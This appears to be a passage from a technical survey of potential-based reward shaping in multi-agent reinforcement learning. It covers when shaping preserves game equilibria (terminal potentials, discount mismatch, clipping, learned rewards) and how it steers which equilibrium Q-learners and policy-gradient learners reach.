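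In a game, the leftover term can create equilibria. Grześ stops the coordination game after two moves and gives a potential of M to s5, the state the agents reach by mismatching, and zero to every other state. With γ = 1, each agent gets M − 10 for a mismatch and 10 for a match. Once M is above 20, mismatching gives both agents a higher reward than matching and becomes an equilibrium.

The potentials needn't be so lopsided. Suppose a designer gives a potential of 5 to the start state s1, 10 to s2, where the agents have to match, 30 to s5, and zero to the rest, again with γ = 1. Entering the risky branch adds 10 − 5 = 5. A match then earns 10 but loses the 10 of potential at s2, so the total over both moves is 5. A mismatch has a reward of −10 but adds 30 − 10 = 20 from shaping, for a total of 15. The safe branch subtracts 5 on the first move and earns 9 on the second, for a total of 4.

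| Outcome | Original return | Shaped return, s5 at 30 | Shaped return, s5 at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Mismatch | −10 | 15 | −15 |
| Safe branch | 9 | 4 | 4 |

With s5 at 30, each agent gains 10 by switching away from a match, so neither matching equilibrium survives. The safe equilibrium disappears too, because agent 1 can always get at least 10 by entering the risky branch, compared with 4 for the safe branch. If agent 2 would play a at s2 with probability q, entering gives agent 1 15 − 10q from playing a and 5 + 10q from playing b, and the larger of these is never below 10. In the new equilibria, agent 1 enters the risky branch and the two agents either play different actions or each choose between a and b with equal probability. Agents that learn to mismatch lose 10 each under the task's own rewards. Setting s5 to zero restores the old equilibria, with every return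 5 below the original.

This condition is easy to miss in the literature. Grześ notes that Devlin and Kudenko did not consider it in their theorem for games, and that Lu and colleagues mentioned it without explaining why it mattered.

### Time limits

Grześ points out that any state where a time limit cuts an episode off counts as final for that episode, although it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) likewise requires a final potential of zero even when an episode is cut off after a fixed number of steps. Without a final potential of zero, agents have a reason to be in a high-potential state when time runs out.

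How much this matters depends on the discount factor. If every episode lasts N moves, the leftover term can change an agent's gain from deviating by at most γ^N times the difference between the highest and lowest potentials. With a difference of 10 and episodes of 100 moves, this bound is about 3.7 when γ = 0.99 and 0.06 when γ = 0.95. An equilibrium of the shaped game is therefore an ε-equilibrium of the original, with ε no larger than this bound.

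Some planning algorithms deliberately leave a non-zero potential at the end. A planner that looks only a few moves ahead can use it as a stand-in for rewards beyond its horizon. Eck and colleagues, whose work Grześ discusses, prove that in this case the optimal policy stays the same in the limit as the horizon grows.

Setting the final potential to zero is correct only if the learner also treats the final state as having no future value. Some programs treat a time limit as an interruption and add the learner's estimate of the value of further play. In the shaped game, that estimate is already lower by Φ_i(s_N), which cancels the potential the agent received on arrival. Such programs should therefore keep the last state's usual potential. Setting it to zero would leave −γ^N Φ_i(s_N) in the return and give agents a reason to avoid high-potential states near the time limit.

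### Mismatched discount factors

The shaping reward must use the same discount factor as the learner. Suppose it uses a different number, β. The added reward can be split into two parts:

βΦ_i(s') − Φ_i(s) = [γΦ_i(s') − Φ_i(s)] + (β − γ)Φ_i(s').

The bracketed term is correct potential-based shaping and cancels as usual. The remaining term adds a separate reward each time the agent enters a state or stays there. Spending time in high-potential states therefore increases an agent's reward if β > γ and reduces it if β < γ.

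Using β = 1 is a natural mistake, because the shaping reward is then the change in potential. With γ = 0.95, the extra reward is only 5% of the potential per step, but it accumulates. An agent that moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 and stays there receives 10 on arrival and 0 at every later step. With β = γ, it would receive 9.5 on arrival and −0.5 at every later step, for a discounted total of zero. A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't solve this, because the extra reward per step is smaller but later rewards are discounted less.

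In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, this mistake can create an equilibrium. Suppose the state CC has a potential of 20 for each agent and the other states have zero. With β = 1, staying in CC adds nothing and leaving it subtracts 20. Starting from CC, two agents that always cooperate earn 30 each, as in the original game. An agent that defects forever against a partner that always cooperates earns 40 − 20 = 20, down from 40 in the original game. Occasional defection is also worse than cooperating, because each defection gains 1 in task reward but forgoes 0.1 × 20 = 2 in extra shaping reward. Always cooperating is therefore a best response to itself, which it wasn't before. A designer might welcome this new equilibrium, even though it exists only because the shaping changed the game.

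In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) knowingly used different discount factors for shaping and learning, 1.0 and 0.95 in most experiments. They trained up to eight agents to carry items between machines in a simulated factory. They judged the practical effect of the mismatch negligible, "at least in our case", based on a scenario in which both factors were 1.0. But that scenario also included emergency signals during which the agents had to stop, and they report no comparison in which only the discount factor changed. They add that deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates with a neural network, have not been proven to reach an optimal policy anyway.

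Ritz and colleagues' experiments are also an odd test of the theorem because they used no task reward, only rewards for changes in a potential that counted finished tasks, elapsed steps and rule violations. If these rewards had canceled completely, every joint policy would have had the same return. The incentives in the mismatched experiments must therefore have come from the parts that did not cancel. The results show that such rewards can train agents to do useful work, but they don't show that a mismatch is harmless in a game that has its own rewards.

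### Potentials that change during training

A designer may update the potentials during training, for example by basing them on the agents' improving value estimates. An update at the wrong moment can stop the shaping rewards from cancelling. Suppose γ = 1 and an agent enters a state with a potential of 10. Before it leaves, an update lowers that potential to 4. Code that looks up both potentials when the agent leaves subtracts 4 instead of 10, so the agent keeps 6 of shaping reward.

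Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prevent this by giving each potential a time as well as a state:

F(s, t, s', t') = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is when the agent arrived in s and t' is when it arrived in s'. In code, this means storing the potential on arrival and subtracting the stored number at the next move. Each number then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, however it was chosen, and the total is again minus the potential of the starting state. The conditions on bounded potentials and on the final state still apply.

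Agents can converge even if the potential never does. Earlier researchers had argued otherwise, and Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials that never converged. In a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, they drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a square. A Q-learner still found the shortest route, although it learned more slowly than without shaping.

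The next experiment used the coordination game, with a payoff of 5 instead of 9 for the safe branch. Each agent drew its own random potentials, and in one version these were deliberately misleading, with values between 35 and 50 for the mismatch state and between 0 and 15 for all others. In 100 runs of each version, the agents never settled on mismatching. But the shaping affected how often they settled on matching rather than the safe branch, so the potentials influenced equilibrium selection even though they contained no useful information.

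Wiewiora proved that a fixed potential has the same effect on a Q-learner as starting its table of estimates at Φ(s) instead of zero. Devlin and Kudenko showed that no starting table can reproduce the effect of a changing potential, because its values are set before the potential changes. When an agent first enters a state whose potential has changed, the change affects only its estimate for the action it just took. Its next choice can therefore differ from that of an agent given only a starting table.

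Deep reinforcement learning makes the bookkeeping harder. Many algorithms keep past moves in a replay buffer and train on them again later, by which time the potential may have changed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares several ways of handling this:

- Code can store both potentials from the time of the move. This keeps the reward the agent actually received, but the buffer then mixes rewards from many versions of the potential.
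- It can recompute both potentials with the current function. Each stored move then has an ordinary fixed-potential reward, but all these rewards change at the next update.
- It can refresh the arrival potential and keep the old departure potential. This breaks the cancellation.

The first two methods are mathematically correct, but they give the learner a target that keeps changing. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which works better. One compromise is to update the potential only occasionally and empty the buffer each time, though this discards experience.

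### Potentials that depend on actions

A designer may know which action is good in a state, and not just which states are good. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, a method they called potential-based advice. In the look-ahead version, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the agent's next action. The terms cancel as before, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action the agent is about to choose. To compare its actions correctly, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each estimate before it chooses.

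Without this correction, shaping can push agents away from the action the designer favors. Suppose two agents each choose once between a and b. Both receive 10 if both play a, 8 if both play b, and 0 if they differ. A designer who favors a gives it a potential of 12 for each agent and gives b a potential of 0. Since no action follows, the added reward is −12 for playing a and 0 for playing b. If both agents play a, each now gets −2, and either could get 0 by switching to b. Both playing a is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the only one left is both playing b. Adding 12 back to each agent's estimate for a restores the original comparison.

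The look-back version instead adds Φ(s, a) − Φ(s⁻, a⁻)/γ, where s⁻ and a⁻ are the previous state and action. When the agent chooses an action, the sum of the remaining shaping terms depends only on its previous action, so it doesn't need to correct its estimates. But the potential of an episode's last action stays in the return unless the code subtracts it at the end.

Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use both versions with several agents and let each agent's potential depend on everyone's actions. This makes the look-ahead correction harder because all agents act at once, so an agent doesn't know exactly how much to add back and has to average over the others' likely actions. The agents are trained with information about all the observations and actions, although each must later act on its own.

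In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning any advice into a changing potential by learning it as a second value function during training. Bahrpeyma recounts that Behboudian and colleagues later showed, in theory and in experiments, that this method can change the optimal policy. This can happen because, by the algebra above, the shaped estimate at time t is off by the current potential of each action, so a correction that uses an earlier potential, or none, leaves an error that differs between actions. Behboudian and colleagues' replacement leaves the rewards unchanged and uses the advice to influence the agent's choice of actions, with less effect over time.

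### Partial observation

In many games, agents observe only part of the state. The shaping terms still cancel, even if a simulator computes the potentials from the full state during training. But an agent that can't tell two states apart must use one estimate for both, so if their potentials differ, the shaping will act like noise in its learning.

A potential that depends on hidden information can also reveal it to the agents. Suppose two agents play a card game, and agent 1's potential depends on agent 2's cards. Agent 1's rewards then carry information about those cards. If agent 1 uses its past rewards to choose actions, as some agents do, it could follow strategies that were impossible in the original game, and the equilibria could change. A designer can avoid this by basing each agent's potential only on that agent's own observations, or by keeping shaped rewards out of the policy's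 inputs.

The potential can also depend on an agent's beliefs, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible states. Bahrpeyma classifies this as a fixed potential over a larger set of states, since the beliefs change but the function doesn't. The code must still subtract the same number it added, so if the agent refines its beliefs between arriving in a state and leaving it, the program should use the stored potential rather than recompute it.

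### Clipping and normalization

Programs often adjust rewards before passing them to the learner, to limit the size of its updates. One common method is clipping, which replaces any reward outside a range such as −1 to 1 with the nearest limit. Clipping can stop the shaping rewards from cancelling out, because a large negative reward may be clipped when the small positive rewards before it were not.

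Suppose an agent moves through four states with potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3, then returns directly to the first, with γ = 1 and no task rewards. Shaping adds 1 for each of the three forward moves and subtracts 3 for the return, so the rewards for a full loop sum to zero. Clipping rewards to [−1, 1] changes the −3 to −1, and each loop then yields a total reward of 2. The agent can now gain reward by going in circles, as the simulated bicycle rider did. A designer can preserve the cancellation by clipping the task's reward before adding the shaping, although clipping the task's reward may itself change the game.

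Normalization rescales rewards by their typical size. Dividing all of an agent's rewards by one fixed positive number is harmless, but many programs keep updating the number. If the divisor is 2 when a potential of 10 is added to the agent's reward and 5 when it is subtracted, the agent gains 5 and loses only 2. Bahrpeyma suggests tracking the task and shaping rewards separately and possibly normalizing them separately. Separate normalization is safe if the scales are fixed, because multiplying a shaping reward by a constant is the same as multiplying its potential by that constant.

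Some programs also subtract the average reward. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1). This doesn't change the equilibria if play never ends. If play ends, the guarantee requires the final state to have zero potential, but here it has the same nonzero potential as every other state. Adding 1 to every reward therefore encourages agents to prolong the episode, and subtracting 1 encourages them to end it early.

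### Rewards learned from rankings

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) trains a neural network to produce shaping rewards for games in which the task's rewards are rare. The network is trained on pairs of recorded trajectories to give a higher total reward to the one that earned more from the task. This training alternates with training the agents, which learn from the network's rewards instead of the task's.

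Abboud and Gal justify this with a theorem that replacing each agent's reward with an equivalent one leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. They call two reward functions equivalent if they rank all trajectories in the same order. For the proof, they hold every agent's policy fixed except agent i's. If nothing is random, each of agent i's policies leads to exactly one trajectory, and the agent's best responses are the policies that lead to the highest-ranked trajectories. An equivalent reward keeps those trajectories at the top, so the best responses and therefore the equilibria stay the same.

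Abboud and Gal state that the game's transitions must be deterministic. Their proof also requires the other agents to act deterministically, although their definition of a policy allows random choices. Once an opponent randomizes, agent i has to weigh several possible trajectories against one another, and their order alone no longer determines which policy is best.

Changing an agent's payoffs can move a mixed equilibrium even if the agent still ranks the outcomes in the same order. Consider a one-shot game in which agent 1 gets 2 if both agents play a, 1 if both play b, and 0 if they differ. Agent 2 also wants to match, but prefers b. Besides the two matching equilibria, there is one in which both agents randomize. In that equilibrium, agent 2 plays a with a probability q that makes agent 1 indifferent between its actions, so 2q = 1 − q and q = 1/3. If agent 1's payoff for matching on a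 rises from 2 to 4, its ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but the condition becomes 4q = 1 − q, and q falls to 1/5. The old mixed strategies are no longer an equilibrium, because when agent 2 plays a with probability 1/3, agent 1 now gets 4/3 from a and only 2/3 from b.

The two matching equilibria survive because they involve no randomness. If agent 2 preferred to mismatch, the mixed equilibrium would be the only one, and the original and changed games would have no equilibrium in common. Randomness in the environment causes the same problem. An agent that prefers a certain 1.5 to an even chance of 2 or 0 will reverse its choice if the 2 becomes a 4. These failures are consistent with Tewolde and Conitzer's result for one-shot games, which shows that a payoff-by-payoff change is guaranteed to preserve equilibria in general only if it is positive affine, a much stronger condition than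 preserving the order of outcomes.

The trained network may not preserve the full ranking. It learns from 16-step segments, but in most of Abboud and Gal's experiments the task gives rewards only every 20 steps, so some segments contain no reward to rank. It also sees only one agent's observation and action at a time. Abboud and Gal base their design on the theorem but acknowledge that it requires an exactly equivalent ranking, which their training only encourages.

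The experimental results on learning speed are encouraging. In the experiments, 8 to 32 agents had to reach a series of goals on a 20-by-20 grid without blocking one another. The method usually beat both unshaped training and a potential based on distance to the goal when rewards were delayed, but it had no advantage when rewards arrived at every step. With too little exploration, the agents sometimes moved back and forth to collect a small reward every other step, and the network learned from this repetition. More exploration reduced the problem. The experiments measured rewards, completed goals and collisions, but did not test whether the learned rewards preserve the game's equilibria.

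A designer who wants both a learned signal and the guarantee can use the network's output as a potential. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this in simulated football. A pretrained model compares an image of the match with a written description of good play, and their similarity is the potential. Ma and colleagues set the potential to zero at the final step and keep the game's own reward. A second model analyzes replays and selects a different description as training proceeds. If the switch happens between episodes, it does not disturb the cancellation, because each episode's shaping rewards add up separately. Inaccurate scores from the pretrained model can mislead the agents during learning, but they do not change the game's equilibria as long as the code treats them as potentials.

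## How potential-based shaping changes which equilibrium is learned

Potential-based shaping, implemented correctly, does not change a game's equilibria, but it can change which one the agents learn. For Q-learners, the shaping rewards have the same effect as starting the value estimates at the potential instead of at zero. Those starting estimates influence what each agent tries first, and therefore what the other agents learn from. Agents that follow the exact gradient of their expected return, however, take the same path with or without shaping.

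### Shaping as a starting guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners with the same learning rate and discount factor. The shaped learner starts with estimates Q_0(s, a) and receives the shaping rewards. The initialized learner starts with Q_0(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task's rewards. If both experience the same sequence of transitions, their estimates change by the same amounts at every step.

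The proof is by induction. Let D(s, a) be the total change in an estimate since training began, which is zero for both learners at the start. Suppose it has been the same for both so far, and the next move goes from s to s' with action a and reward r. The shaped learner then changes its estimate by α times

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q_0(s', a') + D(s', a')] − Q_0(s, a) − D(s, a),

and the initialized learner changes its estimate by α times

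r + γ max [Q_0(s', a') + Φ(s') + D(s', a')] − Q_0(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a).

Φ(s') is the same for every action a', so it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s'). This makes the two expressions identical, so D stays the same for both learners after this move and every later one.

The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. An agent that chooses actions by comparing their estimated values within a state will therefore choose each action with the same probability under either method. This covers ε-greedy agents, and softmax agents, which give higher-rated actions higher probabilities. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to Sarsa, a variant of Q-learning that updates toward the value of the action the agent takes next.

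Devlin and Kudenko extend the proof to games by including every agent's action and reward in each experience. An agent's update still uses only its own action and reward, so the algebra is the same. Replacing a shaped agent with an initialized one does not affect the other agents or the probability that the group reaches each joint policy.

A single Q-learner that keeps exploring eventually corrects a bad starting guess. In a game, the other agents are also learning. If a bad guess leads one agent to avoid part of the game, its partners get little practice there. By the time the agent's estimates improve, avoiding that part may be the right response to how its partners now play. Devlin and Kudenko cite Wellman and Hu, who found that the outcome of learning in a group was highly sensitive to the agents' initial beliefs.

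### Three potentials in the coordination game

Devlin and Kudenko tested this on the coordination game, in which the reward is 10 for matching in the risky branch, −10 for mismatching there and 9 for taking the safe branch. They trained pairs of ε-greedy Q-learners with γ = 1, without shaping and with each of two potentials. Both potentials assigned 5 to the start state s1 and 10 to s2, where the agents have to match. The good potential also assigned 15 to s4, the state after a match, and the bad one assigned 15 to s5, the state after a mismatch. All other states had a potential of zero.

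Each episode has three moves, and the last move takes the agents out of s4, s5 or s6. The table lists the reward for each move in order, followed by the total. The potential after the last move is zero.

| Outcome | No shaping | Good potential | Bad potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0 + 10 + 0 = 10 | 5 + 15 − 15 = 5 | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 |
| Mismatch | 0 − 10 + 0 = −10 | 5 − 20 + 0 = −15 | 5 − 5 − 15 = −15 |
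| Safe branch | 0 + 9 + 0 = 9 | −5 + 9 + 0 = 4 | −5 + 9 + 0 = 4 |

The two potentials give the same total shaping rewards but spread them differently over the moves. This affects a Q-learner because the learner learns about the second move before it has learned the penalty for the third.

Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times for 100,000 episodes. The agents learned to match in 72% of runs without shaping, 100% with the good potential, and 0% with the bad one. Agents with the bad potential learned to take the safe branch instead and never settled on mismatching. Agents did learn to mismatch in a further run with bonuses that were not potential-based. Both potentials also sped up learning. Unshaped agents took about 29,000 episodes to settle, compared with 10,000 for agents with the bad potential. After 2,000 episodes, agents with the good potential already matched more often than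 unshaped agents ever did.

The table suggests why. With the good potential, a first match earns 15, so both agents have a strong reason to repeat the action they just took. The estimated value of entering the risky branch can rise toward 20 at first, well above the 4 for the safe branch, and the agents have time to coordinate before the estimate falls back to 5. With the bad potential, a first match earns 0, so the action's estimated value is no higher than an untried action's. The estimated value of entering can then never exceed 5, so a few mismatches are enough to make the safe branch more attractive.

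It is less clear that the safe outcome these agents reached was an equilibrium. As the first section showed, it is one only if agent 2 would play each action at s2 with probability at most 95%, and a Q-learner usually values one action above the other. Exploration may explain why agent 1 stayed away. If agent 2 takes a random action with probability ε, it misses its higher-valued action half of those times, so trying to match that action has an expected reward of 10 − 10ε. At ε = 0.1 this equals the safe branch's reward of 9, and at higher rates the safe branch is better. Devlin and Kudenko don't give their exploration rate. Learners can also settle on the safe outcome because they no longer visit s2 often enough to find out that they could match there.

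A later version of the experiment, in Devlin (2013), *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had a different result. The safe branch gives a reward of 5, γ is 0.99, the learning rate is 0.5, and exploration starts at 30% and shrinks by 1% per episode over 500 episodes. Unshaped agents learned to match in fewer than 10% of runs. The good potential raised this share considerably, but the potential meant to encourage mismatching raised it even more. Devlin explains that this potential drew the agents into s2, where they had more chances to discover the reward for matching. The random potentials from the previous section also helped. Only a potential that rewarded progress along the safe branch reliably led the agents to the safe outcome.

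The bad potential had the same values in both experiments, yet it prevented matching in one and encouraged it in the other. Several settings changed between the two, so it is unclear which one caused the difference. Still, the results show that a designer can't predict which equilibrium a potential will favor just from which states have high potential.

### Pavlov and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

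Babes and colleagues used the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9. They based their potential on an equilibrium they wanted the agents to reach, in which both agents play Pavlov, cooperating only after a round in which they chose the same action.

At γ = 0.9, an agent that defects once against Pavlov ends up slightly worse off. For other discount factors, it is enough to compare the two rounds that a defection changes. After mutual cooperation, the agent gets 4 and then 1 by defecting once, instead of 3 and 3, so defecting doesn't pay if

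3 + 3γ ≥ 4 + γ,

which means γ must be at least 1/2. The same comparison applies after mutual defection, because Pavlov cooperates then too. After a round in which the agents chose differently, Pavlov gets 1 by defecting and then 3. An agent that cooperates instead gets 0 and then 1, which is worse at any γ. Checking single departures in every state is enough to rule out longer ones, so a pair of Pavlov players is a Markov perfect equilibrium whenever γ is at least 1/2. With general payoffs, the condition is γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). If the temptation T rises to 5, the right-hand side is 1, and no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

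Babes and colleagues set the potential of each state to its value when both agents play Pavlov. At γ = 0.9, this value is 30 after the agents chose the same action and 28 after they chose differently, because both then defect for one round. They implemented the shaping by initializing the Q-table with these values.

The starting table gives both actions the same estimate in every state, but it changes what the agent learns from its first experiences. Suppose both agents have just cooperated and the partner cooperates again. If the agent cooperates too, its update target is 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, which leaves the estimate unchanged. If it defects, the target is 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, so the estimate for defecting falls. For an agent whose estimates start at zero, the first targets are just the rewards, 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so it at first estimates that defecting is better.

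In the experiments, each tested strategy played 40,000 rounds against an ordinary Q-learner in 1,000 runs. The learners took random actions 10% of the time. The table shows the tested strategy's average payoff per round over the last 5,000 rounds, and its median payoff against an opponent that always cooperates.

| Strategy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
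| Q-learning | 1.51 | 2.78 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| Q-learning with shaping | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Always cooperate | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 3.00 |

Shaping mainly made bad runs less common. The lower quartile of payoffs rose from 1.51 to 2.25, while the median barely moved and the upper quartile fell slightly. Ordinary Q-learners often learned to cooperate without shaping. Payoffs stayed below 3 partly because the agents kept exploring. Two Pavlov players who each choose at random 10% of the time would average about 2.73.

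The last column shows that shaping didn't make the agent cooperate unconditionally. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the shaped agent learned to defect and earned as much as the unshaped agent. Tit-for-tat did better against a learner but never took advantage of the unconditional cooperator.

The result depends on how fast the agents learn. The opponent's learning rate was 0.02, twice the shaped agent's. Babes and colleagues report that if the opponent learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to it instead of leading it, and the advantage of shaping disappears. They think this is unavoidable for an agent that has to lead some opponents and follow others.

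The advantage is temporary because each Q-learning update reduces the weight of an estimate's own starting value, which is (1 − α)^n after n updates. With α = 0.01, that is 37% after 100 updates and less than 1% after 500. The influence lasts somewhat longer because the update targets include other estimates with their own starting values, but the opponent still has limited time to learn that cooperation is worthwhile. Meanwhile, an opponent that keeps defecting pushes the shaped agent toward defection. If both cooperated in the previous round and the opponent now defects, the shaped agent's update target is 25.2 for cooperating and 28 for defecting.

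### High and low starting values

Shaping acts as a starting guess, so its effect depends on the values already in the table. Müller and Kudenko illustrate this with a single agent on a 25-by-25 grid. They used the optimal value of each state as the potential, so the shaped reward was 0 for every optimal action and negative for every other action. This is about as much help as a potential can give, yet agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 didn't find a reliable route within 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 has to try every action repeatedly, because each one turns out worse than its estimate. One that starts at −1 may keep choosing the first mediocre action it tries, because even that action turns out better than its estimate. Starting at 0.01 worked best, since the estimates for optimal actions then barely fell while those for other actions quickly dropped below them.

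If all estimates start at the same value Q_init, a first move raises the estimate for its action only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q_init. Müller and Kudenko therefore add a constant to the potential of every non-final state. This preserves the ranking of those states but changes which early moves raise their actions' estimates. In their grid experiments with a reward only at the goal, the agents learned the route within 250,000 steps only when the constant suited the starting values. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a similar finding by Dann and colleagues that how fast ε-greedy agents learn depends on how optimistic the starting values are compared with the potential.

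These results are about how fast a single agent learns. In a game, the same constant could also change the outcome, by making the agents explore more or less before they settle. Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested high and low starting values with two agents that had to collect six flags from a set of rooms and then go to a goal. Each agent could see only its own position and the flags it had picked up. When both had reached the goal, each received 100 for every flag the pair had collected. The discount factor, γ = 0.99, made a faster finish worth more.

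The potentials came from a planner, a program that works out a sequence of high-level steps such as "move to room A" and "take flag A". An agent's potential rose with each completed step of its plan. If the agent left the plan, it kept the potential of the last planned state it had reached, and the potential was zero at the end of the episode. Devlin and Kudenko compared two kinds of plan:

- In a joint plan, the planner divided the flags between the agents, giving two to one and four to the other.
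- With individual plans, each agent planned as if it were alone, so both intended to collect all six flags.

When all estimates started at zero, agents with joint plans consistently collected every flag and earned the most. Agents with individual plans did better than unshaped agents but coordinated poorly. One agent typically went straight to the goal while the other collected all six flags, which took longer. Going straight to the goal was a sensible response to a partner that collected everything, so the conflicting plans may have led the pair to a worse equilibrium.

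Zero is a pessimistic starting value in this game, which has no negative rewards, so agents value the first behavior that earns anything above everything untried and tend to stick with it. Devlin and Kudenko repeated the experiment with all estimates starting at 600, the highest possible reward. Most groups then learned better policies, and the agents with individual plans sometimes found the efficient division of flags on their own. But learning took longer, and with twelve flags it was so slow that they completed only one run of each type.

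Reducing the conflict between the plans also helped. When each agent planned to collect only four or five flags, the group converged faster, and with pessimistic starting values it performed better in the end. Adding a third agent made the individual plans less harmful, because its starting position left fewer flags in dispute and each agent learned to collect some flags.

### Simulated soccer

Devlin also tested potentials in two games from RoboCup, a robot soccer project. In one, KeepAway, three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers. The keepers without the ball learned where to move, while fixed rules controlled the takers and the keeper with the ball. The potential was twice the total distance from the keeper nearest the ball to its two teammates, which encouraged the keepers to spread out.

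Over 30 runs, keepers trained with shaping learned to hold the ball significantly longer than those trained without it (p = 1 × 10⁻⁸), in about the same training time. When the keepers received a different description of the field, shaping made them learn faster, but the evidence that it improved their final play was weaker (p = 0.07).

In TakeAway, the takers learned and the keepers followed fixed rules. Devlin tried a potential for spreading out, advice that one taker should tackle while the others marked opponents, and a combination of the two. With two takers and three keepers, the results depended on the size of the pitch:

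| Pitch | Effect of shaping on the takers |
|---|---|
| 20 × 20 m and 30 × 30 m | No significant difference |
| 40 × 40 m | Better at first, equal after two hours of training, worse after eight |
| 50 × 50 m | Much better at first, no significant difference after eleven hours |

On the 40-meter pitch, all three kinds of shaping sped up the takers' early learning but worsened their final play. With more players on a pitch of the same size, the potential that encouraged spreading out improved final play, both with three takers against four keepers (p = 3 × 10⁻⁸) and with four against five (p = 0.007).

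The takers all had the same goal, so worse final performance was worse for every learner. Devlin attributes the difference to convergence on a different joint policy, which fits the results from the small games. But no one can list the equilibria of a game this large, and the agents estimated values from a limited set of features, so the worse teams may have reached a poor equilibrium or none at all.

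The effect of shaping also depends on the type of learner. In a small grid game with two agents and two goals, Devlin found that shaping sped up learning for independent Q-learners but did not improve their final policies. Agents that learned the values of joint actions needed shaping to find a suitable policy with the standard settings, and shaping also improved their final policy with other settings.

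### Policy-gradient learners

Many current systems use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return, rather than choosing actions from a table of estimates. The equivalence between shaping and changing the table's starting values doesn't apply to these methods, since there may be no table to initialize.

If each agent could calculate its gradient exactly, potential-based shaping would have no effect. As Garrido-Merchán notes, shaping shifts an agent's value by the same constant under every joint policy. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient of the value with respect to the agent's parameters. Two groups of agents that start with the same parameters and take steps of the same size would therefore follow the same path to the same outcome, whatever the potential.

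In the coordination game, suppose every action starts with a probability of 50%. The risky branch is worth 0 on average and the safe branch is worth 9, so the exact gradient makes agent 1 choose the risky branch less and less often. At s2 the gradient is zero, because neither agent gains by favoring an action while the other chooses at random. The agents end up at the safe outcome, still mixing equally at s2, and these policies form a Markov perfect equilibrium. The good potential changes these values to −5 and 4. The difference is still 9, so the gradient learners end up at the safe outcome again, although Q-learners with this potential learned to match in every run.

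Real agents estimate the gradient from sampled play. The simplest method, REINFORCE, makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. With shaping, the return from state s onward falls by Φ(s), whichever action the agent takes. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that this leaves the average update unchanged. An agent's action probabilities sum to 1, so raising one must lower others, and a term that is the same for every action cancels out on average.

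Shaping can still make individual updates more or less noisy. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that potential-based shaping doesn't change the expected policy-gradient update but can increase the variance of individual updates. For example, an agent might choose with equal probability between two actions, one returning 10 and the other 8. With a softmax policy, the estimated gradient for the first action's preference is half the return if the agent picks that action, and minus half the return if it picks the other.

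| Potential of the state | Estimate after first action | Estimate after second action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −9 | 9.5 | −8.5 | 0.5 |

A potential of 9 removes the noise, and a potential of −9 doubles it. In a game with several equilibria, noise can change which one the agents reach, because a few unlucky updates early in training can send them toward a different one.

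Many policy-gradient methods also train a critic, a second function that estimates the value of each state. The agent then judges a move by the error

r + γV(s') − V(s),

where V is the critic's estimate. With shaping, the correct estimate is lower by Φ(s), and a critic that has learned this gives the same error as before. But a new critic hasn't learned it yet. If its estimates start at zero, the error includes the full shaping reward, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and the agent is drawn toward states with high potential. This pull weakens as the critic learns to subtract the potential, but by then the agents may have settled into a different pattern of play. Starting the critic at −Φ(s) would remove the effect completely.

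The argument requires a potential that depends only on the state. With look-ahead advice, policy-gradient agents need the same kind of correction that Q-learners do. *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies this correction to the critic's target.

A designer who wants policy-gradient agents to reach a particular equilibrium can also change the update rule instead of the rewards. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) study a correction that makes each agent account for how its behavior will affect what the others learn. This correction changes the expected update, which a potential does not, and they prove that under certain conditions it raises the probability of entering the region from which learning leads to the desired equilibria.

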